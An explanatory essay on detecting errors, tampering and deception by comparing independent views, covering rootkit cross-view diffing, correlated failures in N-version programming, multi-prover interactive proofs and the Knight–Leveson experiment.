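# Comparing Independent Views of a System to Detect Deception or Tampering

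## What a disagreement between two views proves, and what agreement does not

Comparing independent views can reveal errors, tampering and lies when nobody has the right answer to check against. An investigator gets two accounts of the same thing from sources that should agree and looks for differences. Engineers use the method on software and aircraft instruments, police use it on suspects, and researchers use it on language models.

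On a Windows machine, the command "dir" lists the files in a folder. The request passes down through several layers of system software, and the answer comes back up through the same layers. Malicious software in one of those layers can remove its own files from the answer, so the user sees a listing that looks normal. The files are still on the disk, which has its own index, the Master File Table. *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) describes a tool that reads this index directly and compares it with the ordinary listing. If a file appears in the index but not in the listing, some program has probably hidden it.

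### The parts of a comparison

The listing and the index are both views. A view is an account of a system's state or behaviour that reaches the investigator by one route, such as a program's output, a witness's statement or a model's answer. The comparator is the person or program that checks whether the views differ. For the two file lists, it is a short piece of code. In other settings, it may be a police interviewer or a second language model acting as a judge.

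A discrepancy is a difference between views that honest, working sources would not produce. Many differences are innocent. Wang and colleagues note that a file may be created in the short gap between the two scans, or that a harmless bug may give a file a name too long for the upper layers of Windows to handle. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, can also differ innocently. As McKeeman (1998) points out in *Differential Testing for Software*, the C language standard leaves some constructs undefined and leaves others to the compiler's makers, so two compilers can treat the same program differently and both be correct. Whoever builds a comparison therefore has to decide beforehand which differences count. When McKeeman tested compilers, the test programs printed only a few significant digits of each fractional number because differences in rounding were of no interest.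 However, a comparator that tolerates small differences also lets small errors through.

Comparison would be unnecessary if we had an oracle, meaning a source of correct answers to check outputs against. Oracles are scarce, so comparison checks an output against a second attempt at the answer instead. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call the difficulty of telling a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour the "test oracle problem", and they see it as a bottleneck for automated testing. McKeeman attributes the difficulty to the complexity of modern software, which makes so much testing necessary but also makes it impractical to know in advance what a test should produce.

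The second view can still be wrong, even when it is more reliable than the first. Wang and colleagues call data that a scanner collects from inside the suspect machine a "truth approximation", because malicious software with enough privileges could interfere with that scan as well.

### Why disagreement and agreement are unequal evidence

Suppose two views answer the same question about the same thing at the same moment, and the question has one right answer. If the answers differ, at least one of them is wrong. This follows from logic alone, however unreliable the sources are. The disagreement does not show which view is wrong, and both may be. In the case of the missing file, the investigator's justification for blaming the listing comes from outside the comparison, from knowledge of where malicious software usually sits and what its makers have to gain by hiding a file.

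If the answers agree, both views may be right, or both may be wrong in the same way, which is called false agreement. The comparator detects no difference in either case.

How strongly agreement supports an answer depends partly on how many answers are possible. Any two wrong views agree when the only options are "yes" and "no". But if the answer is long, such as a star's position to many digits, two careless sources would seldom give the same wrong answer by chance, so a match is much better evidence. This reasoning fails if something pushed both sources towards the same mistake.

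Two views fail independently when knowing that one is wrong on a case tells you nothing about whether the other is wrong on it. In a common-mode failure, several views go wrong on the same case from a shared cause. According to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, faults with a common cause generally produce errors so alike that the detection mechanism cannot tell them apart, while faults with separate causes usually produce different errors. The paper allows exceptions in both directions, and singles out omissions as a case where unrelated faults may look alike. For example, two lists that lack the same entry look identical, whatever the reason each lacks it.

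In the nineteenth century, people preparing logarithm tables for the survey of Ireland compared existing tables and found the same six errors in several sets that seemed independent. A wider search found these errors in thirteen sets published in London between 1633 and 1822, in others from Paris, Berlin and Florence, and in a set in Chinese characters. The earliest table with the errors dated from 1628, and later compilers had evidently copied it or one another. Because the tables shared a source, agreement among a dozen of them confirmed a value no better than one table did.

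A historian can trace copied errors, but people working separately can also make the same error, which is more troubling. Two people separately calculated the position of the star χ Cephei for a catalogue, and their results matched in every figure and were wrong. The astronomer Francis Baily, who already suspected an error, recalculated the position and at first got the same wrong number. None of the three had copied another. Presumably some step in the calculation made a particular slip likely, and all three made it. Keeping workers apart prevents copying, but their errors may still not be independent, because they all face the same difficulties in the task.

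Agreement between two views is only as convincing as the reasons for thinking that the views would err independently. To quantify the strength of this evidence, an investigator needs to estimate the probability that both views share the same error.

### Three kinds of comparison

One way to get two views is to give different makers the same task, as when two friends each add up a restaurant bill and compare totals. McKeeman's compiler tests run the same program through several companies' compilers and treat a difference in the results as a sign of a possible bug. The method is good at catching a slip that only one maker makes. It is weak against anything the makers share, such as a misprinted price on the menu that both friends include in their totals.

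Another way is to take different routes to the same object. At closing time a shopkeeper counts the cash in the till and compares it with the sales on the till roll. Both reflect the same day's trade, just as the "dir" listing and the index both describe the same disk. The comparison works only if the tampering affects one route and not the other. An assistant who rings up a sale and then pockets a banknote changes only the count, so the shopkeeper notices. The count and the roll still agree if the assistant pockets the money without ringing up the sale.

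The remaining possibility is to observe the same agent, meaning anyone or anything that answers questions or makes choices, in different circumstances. A diner might compare how clean a restaurant's kitchen is on the day of an announced inspection with how clean it is on an ordinary Tuesday. Both views share the agent's mistaken beliefs, so a cook who sincerely thinks that chicken is safe at room temperature will leave it out on both days. The comparison can detect conduct that changes with the circumstances, so it suits cases where the worry is that someone behaves well only under observation.

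Wang and colleagues compare two views of a machine's state taken at effectively the same moment. The more common practice is to compare the machine's state on two dates. They write that this catches a broader range of malicious software, but also picks up many legitimate changes that someone must filter out. Comparing an agent with itself at different times has the same problem, because a difference can have an innocent cause. For example, a kitchen can be dirtier on Tuesday because the dishwasher broke on Monday.

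### Raising an alarm and taking a vote

An old sailors' rule was to take one chronometer or three to sea, but not two. Navigators used these precise clocks to work out longitude. If two clocks disagree, the navigator knows that at least one is wrong but can't tell which. With three, the navigator can use the time shown by the two that agree, which will be right as long as no more than one clock has failed.

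The rule slightly undervalues the second clock. A navigator cannot tell from a single chronometer that it is wrong, but a disagreement between two shows that at least one is. That warning is useful wherever someone has the time and means to investigate. A security team can take a suspect computer out of service and examine it for a week. An aircraft's flight computers need some answer immediately, which is the argument for voting.

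Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses decision theory's terms for two errors a tester can make. A miss is believing the program has passed when it did something wrong, and a false alarm is believing it has failed when it behaved properly. Kaner is describing what testers call oracles, which in practice are fallible aids to judgement, and any comparator can make the same two errors. Making a comparator stricter generally reduces misses but increases false alarms.

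A different weakness of voting is that it can hide the disagreement it resolves. If one of three units has failed and the other two outvote it, the output still looks correct, but the system has lost its protection against the next failure. Avižienis and colleagues warn of this gradual and possibly fatal loss of redundancy, and say that practical systems generally detect the error as well as masking it.

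A common-mode failure also undermines a majority vote more than an alarm that goes off at any difference. Three days before a check flight on 27 November 2008, a maintenance company rinsed an Airbus A320 with water without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. French investigators concluded, FlightGlobal reported, that water entered at least two of the three sensors and froze at cruising altitude. According to the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight. The crew did not realise that the sensors had failed, and the aircraft stalled during a low-speed test and crashed near Perpignan. Two sensors that stick in steady flight will tend to stick at similar angles and keep giving similar readings. A majority vote would then accept their readings over those of a third sensor that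 still worked. An alarm triggered by any difference among the three would at least show that one reading differed from the others.

### Accidental faults and deceivers

Accidental faults are not affected by the comparison. A frozen sensor would have failed in the same way if its readings were not being compared with those of two other sensors. Engineers can therefore count how often components have disagreed in the past and expect a roughly similar rate in the future, as long as conditions stay the same.

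That expectation fails when there is a deceiver. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, distinguishes Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident, from Satan's computer, which an intelligent opponent controls and whose answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines identify each other over a network that an enemy may control. Such a protocol may have only two to five messages, yet a serious flaw went unnoticed for twelve years in one well-known design and for seventeen in another. The protocols worked well enough between honest parties, but that was almost no evidence of how they would fare against someone looking for the one sequence of messages that broke them.

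Someone can deliberately make two views agree. A suspect who expects the police to question a friend separately can agree a story with that friend beforehand, creating a common-mode failure that makes their statements match. The police can't judge the value of this match from how often honest witnesses have agreed in the past. That value depends on whether the suspect knew the statements would be compared, could reach the friend, and could predict the questions.

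Even so, the check takes away one way of hiding. *Strider GhostBuster*, an account of the file-comparing tool written before the 2005 report, sums up the hider's predicament: "The best way to hide is not trying to hide." Malicious software that leaves its files in the ordinary listing creates no discrepancy, but the user can then see those files, and any antivirus program that recognizes them can detect them. The deceiver has to look for another way to hide, which may or may not be harder.

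### Inconsistency and lying

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but it does not show that anyone lied. To lie is to say something one believes to be false, with the aim of misleading, and a comparison reveals only what was said. Honest sources can contradict themselves through forgetfulness or noise. A forgetful witness describes a car as red on Monday and brown on Friday. A bathroom scale shows 71.2 kilograms and a minute later 71.6, and a language model that picks its words partly at random may give conflicting answers to the same question.

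A source may also be undecided. Someone with no settled preference between two flats may name the first when an agent asks in the morning and the second in the afternoon. Neither answer misreports a preference, because there was none to report. The argument that a disagreement exposes an error assumes that the question has one right answer. That assumption fails here, as it does when two compilers differ on a construct that the C standard leaves undefined.

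An investigator can first ask the same question several times in the same circumstances, to learn how much the source's answers vary when nothing is at stake, and then change the circumstances. If a witness's account shifts as much between two friendly interviews as between a friendly one and a hostile one, the hostility doesn't explain the shift. The direction of the shifts also helps, because random variation scatters answers both ways, while a liar's answers should lean towards what the liar wants others to believe. Honest memory can be self-serving too, so a lean is evidence of deceit but not proof.

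Consistency is also an unreliable sign of honesty. A liar with a short, rehearsed story may repeat it more consistently than an honest person trying to remember a confusing evening, so an interviewer who only counts contradictions could suspect the wrong person.

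## Theory: how much a second view adds

Suppose two views are each wrong in one case out of a hundred. If they fail independently, the probability that both are wrong on the same case is the product of their error rates, p₁ × p₂, which here is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. With a third independent view that has the same error rate, the probability that all three are wrong is one in a million. Engineers have long multiplied failure rates this way for redundant hardware, whose parts mostly wear out separately. When the views come from people or programs tackling the same problem, this calculation usually underestimates how often they are wrong together.

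### Why separate work produces shared errors

The standard explanation of how much a second view adds comes from software. Some engineers had several teams write the same program separately, hoping that most versions would be right whenever one was wrong. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) worked out what such a system can achieve. It treats developing a version as drawing a program at random from all those that programmers might write to a given specification, so two teams that never communicate make two separate draws. Each input has a difficulty, θ, the proportion of these possible programs that fail on it. For flight control software, *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) suggests that landing in turbulent wind shear is a more difficult input than level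 flight in calm air.

On one known input, the first version fails with probability θ. The second version is a separate draw, so it also fails with probability θ whatever the first one did, and both fail with probability θ². In service, however, the inputs vary. A single version's failure rate is the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, or E[θ] in mathematical notation. The rate at which both versions fail is the average of θ². An average of squares exceeds the square of the average by the variance, which measures how widely the values are spread:

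E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the rate for independent failures. A variance is never negative, so two versions from the same collection will on average fail together at least that often. They match that rate only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 10% of a program's inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of zero. Each version fails on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of inputs. Both fail on 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.1%, which is ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. The rate is higher because the first version fails only on hard inputs, and the second version has a 10% chance of failing on each of those.

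The second version is still worth having because it is right in 90% of the cases where the first is wrong, though this would be 99% if their failures were independent. A single version's answer is wrong one time in a hundred. If the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no", an answer that both versions give is wrong about one time in a thousand, compared with about one time in ten thousand if failures were independent.

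When there are more than two possible outputs, two views can both be wrong and still disagree, so false agreement is rarer than joint failure. Eckhardt and Lee count all joint failures alike, whether or not the wrong outputs match, because they assume that nobody can safely step in when a critical system has no majority output. For an investigator who only wants an alarm, any disagreement is enough, so their figure is an upper limit on the errors that go unnoticed.

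The trouble comes from the spread of difficulty across inputs rather than its level. If every input in the example had a difficulty of 0.01, each version would still fail on 1% of inputs, but the pair would fail on only 0.01%. The more the errors concentrate in a few hard places, the less a second version helps. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows how large this effect can be, using an imagined program that faces five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of the traffic and never causes a failure, while the difficulty of the other four ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A single version fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying the two versions' failure rates would predict that the pair fails 0.0034% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as much. When one version fails, the other also fails in nearly two cases out of three.

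Adding more versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with difficulties between zero and 0.1. To bring the failure rate below one in a billion, a majority vote would need five versions if failures were independent, but seventeen under their assumed spread of difficulty.

On some inputs, a majority vote is more likely to fail than a single version. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a single version has a 60% chance of failing and a majority of three has a 64.8% chance. As the number of versions grows, that chance approaches 100%. Such inputs may be rare, but they keep the overall failure rate above some minimum, however many versions are added.

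These results are averages over all the pairs that the teams might have produced. *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) points out that one actual pair may have no failures in common, while in another every failure of one version may also be a failure of the other. An engineer can't use the model to find out which kind of pair has been delivered. Measuring the difficulty of even one input would require commissioning many versions of the program and running them all on it. The model's practical use is as a warning against multiplying error rates just because the teams worked apart. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 separately written programs, described in the next section, showed that the warning was justified.

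The same reasoning applies when someone checks one piece of work twice. Littlewood and colleagues (2000) replace inputs with faults in a program, and define a fault's difficulty as the probability that a given checking method misses it. A fault that survives the first check is probably one that the method tends to miss, so a second check by the same method finds fewer faults than it would if the two checks were independent.

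### Using different methods

The obvious remedy is to have the second proofreader read the letter aloud, or backwards. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each input now has two difficulties, θA for method A and θB for method B. On a known input both versions fail with probability θA × θB. Averaging over the inputs gives

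E[θAθB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. So a pair can, in principle, do better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

In the earlier example, 10% of inputs had a difficulty of 0.1. Suppose this is true for both methods, but their hard inputs may differ. If the hard inputs are all the same, the methods fail together on 0.1% of inputs, as before. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, they fail together on 0.05%, which is five times the independent rate of 0.01%. If a tenth are, which is the overlap expected by chance, they fail together at the independent rate. If there is no overlap, they never fail together, although each method fails as often as before.

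Even a partial difference between methods helps if neither method is better than the other, meaning that two versions made by method A would fail together as often as two made by method B. Because (θA − θB)² can't be negative, θAθB is never more than the average of θA² and θB². A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often, on average, than a pair made by one method, so Eckhardt and Lee's figure is the worst case under this condition.

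If one method is clearly worse, its extra errors may outweigh the benefit of using different methods. The rule is also unreliable for majority votes. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues say that one can construct cases in which three versions made by three equally good methods do worse under a two-out-of-three vote than three made by one method.

Negative covariance has been hard to find in practice. According to the same review, Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive for Knight and Leveson's data and negative for an experiment in which researchers had planted errors, which the review calls a rather contrived case. The second calculation needed 13 programs made by one method and 29 by the other, far more than any real project would have. Negative covariance seems more realistic when people are choosing testing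 methods, because they often know which sorts of fault a given test tends to miss.

Both models assume that the teams have no influences in common while they work. Salako and Strigini drop this assumption. Suppose a client may bring forward the delivery date for both teams, and that on some input the difficulty is 0.3 when they are rushed and 0.1 when they are not. If the two situations are equally likely, each version fails on that input 20% of the time. Independence would give a 4% chance that both fail, but the actual chance is 5%, the average of 9% when rushed and 1% when not. The versions are therefore dependent even on a single known input, which adds another covariance to the formula.

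Completely isolating the teams is not always best. A correction to the specification may spread one person's view of the problem to both teams, but it also removes a mistake that both might otherwise have built in. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication protected against errors in the requirements.

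### The error rate of one particular pair

An investigator usually has two actual views rather than a population of possible ones. Their separate error rates do not settle how often both are wrong. *Correlation-Based And-Operations Can Be Copulas* (2023) deals with one piece of information that does settle it, the correlation between the two events. Score each view 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The covariance of the scores is the probability P that both are wrong, minus p₁p₂. The standard deviation of each score is √(p(1 − p)). The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and rearranging gives

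P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the first view is wrong 10% of the time and the second is wrong 5% of the time. If ρ is zero, both are wrong 0.5% of the time. If ρ is only 0.2, the second term adds 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 1.3 percentage points, for a total of about 1.8%.

Without any knowledge of the correlation, an investigator can still set limits, known as the Fréchet bounds. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The Frechet Probability Bounds* (2015), gives them as

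max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two views can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so here both are wrong at most 5% of the time. The lower limit is zero, because errors this rare may never coincide. The lower limit is above zero only if the two error rates add up to more than 100%, which forces some overlap. In this example, these limits keep ρ between about −0.08 and 0.69.

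The table shows what these figures mean for someone comparing the two views on a yes-or-no question.

| How the errors are related | Both wrong | First view's errors that the second exposes | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Independent | 0.5% | 95% | 0.6% |
| ρ = 0.2 | 1.8% | 82% | 2.0% |
| They coincide as often as possible | 5% | 50% | 5.3% |

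In the last row, the agreed answers are wrong slightly more often than the second view's answers overall. The second view is wrong only when the first is wrong too, so it is right whenever the two disagree. Leaving out the disagreements removes only correct answers from the second view and raises its error rate, so in this case agreement with the first view is no reason to trust the second more.

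Measuring the correlation requires cases with known answers, but the lack of known answers was the reason for comparing views in the first place. A sample of such cases may be enough if errors are common. In 1,000 cases, the expected number of joint errors is about 5 under independence and 18 if ρ is 0.2, so the difference should be visible. If each view is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the expected rate under independence is one joint error in a million cases, and confirming that would take several million known answers.

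A simpler warning sign of shared errors is a low rate of disagreement between the views. On yes-or-no questions, the two views in the table should disagree in 14% of cases if their errors are independent, but in only 11.4% if ρ is 0.2. An investigator who knows each view's error rate should suspect shared errors if the views disagree less often than they would with independent errors. A later section describes measurements of shared errors between AI models.

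### When someone chooses the errors

A deceiver can deliberately raise the correlation between the errors. Suppose a dishonest bookkeeper can falsify 10% of the entries in a ledger and 5% of the matching invoices. Falsifying them at random would put errors in both records in only 0.5% of cases, and the ledger and the invoice would differ in another 14%. A more careful bookkeeper falsifies only the entries whose invoices are also falsified, and makes each pair match. This raises the joint error rate to its upper bound of 5%, and the auditor finds no differences.

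Some accidental errors appear in one view and some in the other, but a deceiver gains nothing from an error that appears in only one. The upper bound is therefore the safer assumption when someone may be tampering with both views.

A deceiver who can also choose the cases may do more damage than the bound suggests. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies Littlewood and Miller's formula to two intrusion detectors, which watch a computer system for signs of attack. The inputs are now attacks, and θA and θB are the probabilities that detectors A and B miss a given attack. The averages depend on how common each attack is, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the attackers control this.

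Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of attack. The first detector misses ten kinds, the second misses five, and only one kind gets past both, so together they miss 1% of attacks. An attacker who discovers this shared weakness will use only that kind of attack and will get through every time. The 5% upper bound no longer applies, because each detector now misses 100% of the attacks it faces.

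Error rates for each kind of attack are therefore more useful than an overall average. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack, A and B. The first detector misses 20% of A and none of B, while the second misses none of A and 10% of B. Their overall error rates are again 10% and 5%, and the bound on joint failure is again 5%. But for each kind of attack, one detector never fails, so the true joint rate is zero and changing the mix doesn't help the attacker. This holds only if the attacker can't find a special case of A or B that both detectors miss.

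Some people in computer security object to using probabilities here because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender is still uncertain about what an attacker will do and when, and that probability is the right way to describe that uncertainty. This seems correct, but the probabilities are then judgements about an opponent.

How much a second view hinders a deceiver depends on what the views share. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the thirteen root servers that help direct internet traffic. If an intruder has to guess a different password for each server, breaking into all thirteen takes about thirteen times the effort of breaking into one. But if the servers all run software with the same hidden flaw, an intruder who finds it can break into all of them.

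### Witnesses who cannot confer

So far the deceiver has been free to coordinate the two views. An investigator can sometimes prevent this, at least while asking the questions. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) studied an extreme version of this. Two provers want to convince a verifier that a mathematical claim is true. The provers have unlimited computing power and may be lying, while the verifier has only a modest computer and can toss coins. Before the questioning starts, the provers can agree on any strategy and share a list of random numbers. After that, they can't send each other messages or see what the verifier asks the other. Ben-Or and colleagues compare them to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and now sit in separate rooms.

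A colouring puzzle shows how separation helps. Four points are joined by six lines, one between each pair. The provers claim that they can colour the points with three colours so that no line has the same colour at both ends. The claim is false because at least two of the four points must share a colour, and a line joins them.

In each round the verifier tosses a coin. On heads, the verifier picks one point at random and asks each prover for its colour, and the answers must match. On tails, the verifier picks a line at random and asks each prover for the colour of a different end, and the answers must differ. Neither prover knows which type of question the other has received.

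The provers' best plan is to agree beforehand on a colour for every point:

- If they use the same list, they always pass on heads. But at least one of the six lines has two ends of the same colour, and the verifier picks it with probability ½ × ⅙, or 1 in 12.
- If their lists differ on even one point, the verifier exposes them with probability at least ½ × ¼, or 1 in 8, by asking both about that point.

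Choosing between lists at random doesn't help, because each possible choice carries at least the same risk. Lying provers therefore fail at least 1 round in 12 on average, whatever strategy they use. They have less than a 1% chance of passing 53 rounds in a row, and about one chance in 6,000 of passing 100. With a different drawing that does have a valid colouring, provers could pass every round by sticking to that colouring.

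If the provers can confer during a round, they can make a false claim pass every time, so adding rounds doesn't help. They give the same colour when the verifier has asked them both about the same point, and different colours when it has asked about two different points. A single prover who hears both questions can do the same.

The verifier needs both types of question. If it asked only about lines, one prover could always say "red" and the other always "blue". The matching questions force the provers to work from a single list, and the verifier uses the line questions to look for the flaw that any such list must contain. A lone prover can invent each answer to suit the previous ones, but a prover who doesn't know the other's question has to answer as if from a fixed list.

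Ben-Or and colleagues mainly wanted to do cryptography without unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard. They used separation to let one prover commit to a secret bit, 0 or 1, that the other would reveal later. The provers share a random number r, which is 0, 1 or 2. The verifier tosses a coin and tells only the first prover the result. That prover adds the bit to r on heads or to −r on tails, and sends the remainder after dividing by 3. The verifier learns nothing about the bit at this stage because r is random. Later the second prover reveals r, and the verifier works out the bit. To change the bit, the second prover would have to shift r up or down by one, but the right direction depends on the coin toss, which that prover doesn't know. A lie therefore fails half the time, and repeating the procedure makes a successful lie as unlikely as the verifier wants.

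### How far separation extends what a verifier can check

Theorists have worked out exactly which claims a verifier can check with each arrangement of provers. They summarise the answers in three equations between classes of problems.

According to *Zero-Knowledge Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, a single prover can convince the verifier of the answers to exactly those problems that a computer could solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length (IP = PSPACE). One such problem is working out whether the first player can force a win in certain board games.

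MIP = NEXP covers two or more provers who can't confer. The verifier can now check claims whose full proofs may be exponentially long, too long for the verifier to read. For example, a short computer program might describe a network with more points than there are atoms in the universe, and the provers might claim that three colours are enough to colour it. The simple colouring game would take too long on such a network, because a single bad line would almost never come up. The actual proof systems solve this by making the provers encode their answers so that a flaw anywhere shows up in many places.

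When Ben-Or and colleagues wrote their paper, they did not know whether two provers could prove more than one could. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, wrote only that extra provers "apparently" added power. NEXP contains everything in PSPACE, and theorists believe that it contains much more. Ben-Or and colleagues did prove that a third prover adds nothing to what two can establish. A third chronometer helped the navigator in the previous section identify the faulty one, but the verifier only needs to check whether the provers' answers are consistent with each other and does not need to identify the prover at fault.

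MIP* = RE, proved in 2020, covers provers who share entangled quantum particles. Measurements on such particles can be correlated in ways that no list prepared in advance could reproduce, although the particles can't carry a message. This helps liars in some games, but the verifier can also set tests that honest provers pass only by using the entanglement in a particular way, which gives the verifier more control over them. In principle, such provers can convince the verifier of any true claim that an unlimited search would eventually confirm. One example is the claim that a given computer program will eventually stop, which no computer can decide correctly for every program.

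### What "no communication" assumes

The guarantee does not require the provers to make independent errors. They may have planned everything together, and may even be identical copies of each other. This is a great advantage over comparing separately written programs, where the value of agreement depends on how correlated the programs' errors are, which is hard to measure. The guarantee depends instead on how the provers are questioned.

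Neither prover may learn anything about the other's question before answering, whether through a message or through a hint from the verifier. The questions must also be unpredictable. If the provers in the colouring game knew which line was coming, they could prepare two different colours for its ends. Separate rooms may be enough for people, but computers can exchange signals in a fraction of a second. Distance is a stronger barrier, since no signal travels faster than light. Provers 300 kilometres apart can't confer if both must answer within a millisecond of receiving their questions.

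How well separate questioning works also depends on the kind of claim. The colouring game works because a false claim has no consistent set of answers behind it, so any list the provers prepare contains a flaw for the verifier to find. False claims about events often do have a consistent set of answers. Two suspects who falsely say they spent the evening in a restaurant could in principle agree on every detail, from the table to the bill, and never contradict each other. Questioning them separately can expose details they forgot to agree on, but if their story is complete, the investigator needs other evidence.

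## Controlled experiments: programs written separately from one specification

There are theoretical reasons to expect separately written programs to fail together, but experiments are needed to measure how often they do. In the experiments below, several people or AI systems write the same program from one specification. Researchers then run every version on the same inputs and check the answers against a trusted reference program, called an oracle. This lets them count false agreements that an engineer comparing two programs in service would miss.

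### N-version programming and its early uses

Voting among three copies of a part protects hardware, but three copies of one program would share every bug. In the late 1970s, Chen and Avižienis therefore proposed N-version programming, in which a system takes a vote among N separately written versions of a program. Eckhardt and Lee later analysed this method.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two early uses. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew flew on with backup procedures. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals, and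 any difference between the programs' outputs turned the signals red. Two versions were enough in both cases because each system had a safe response to a disagreement.

Where possible, later designs used alarms rather than voting. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes Airbus flight controls in which one computer monitors another that runs different software. If the two disagree, the pair shuts down and another pair with a different mix of software takes over. The Canadian CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that each trigger their own shutdown mechanism, so they need no voter.

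Supporters hoped that the method would also save money. Each version could be less reliable than a lone program must be, and testers could run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accept any output on which the two agreed. Someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. All of this depended on separately written versions rarely failing on the same input. Two earlier experiments could not test whether that was true because the researchers had treated agreement between versions as proof that both were right.

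### The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, had 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The program receives up to 100 two-dimensional radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results into a decision. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no values. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of these values differed from the reference program's.

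The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other, but they could consult any textbook. They sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the correction. They all used a supplied function to compare fractional numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures. Each student received 15 worked examples. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set, so that the test would not remove the same faults from all of them.

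Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs, each representing an unusual event on the radar. If such an event happened every ten minutes, a million would take about twenty years.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, three on 343, four on 242, and between five and eight on the other 119. If each version had failed independently at its own rate, the expected total would have been about 126. The difference is 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

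The tenfold excess understates the overlap because an input on which eight versions failed counts only once. If we count pairs instead, two versions picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.4 if they had failed independently. A second version was still usually a good check, because when one version was wrong, another picked at random was right about 98% of the time.

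Despite that average, some pairs offered no protection. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, so comparing the two would never have provided a right answer when the Virginia program was wrong.

### How separate programmers came to fail together

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One was in a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can take one point as the corner of an angle and measure the angle between the lines to the other two. If the points are in line, the angle is zero when the corner point is at one end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle. More than one student checked only for zero. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blame an incomplete understanding of geometry, since the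 specification was clear.

Programs that contain the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

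Different mistakes can also produce joint failures. Bishop describes one way this happens, which he calls error masking. Suppose an output is "yes" if any of several conditions is true. If a program wrongly calculates one condition, the error affects the output only when all the other conditions are false. Whether they are false depends on the input, which is the same for every version, so hidden errors in different versions show up on the same inputs. If all the other conditions are false on one input in a hundred, two versions with unrelated internal errors will fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their visible failures were independent. The launch-interceptor task contains many such conditions, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case for this effect.

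Occasionally, two programs have faults that can never produce the same wrong answer. In an experiment with programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, Bishop and others found pairs of faults in which one program could err only by giving a 1 when the correct output was 0, and the other only by giving a 0 when the correct output was 1. At least one of the two was therefore right on any input.

### The critics and the reply

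Avižienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph raised the strongest objections. They said that the student programmers' "casual programming process" was not N-version programming as developed at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that their versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, while those in an earlier UCLA experiment had failed on 27%. They conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard. They also doubted that professionals would have done better, because an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that coincided with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

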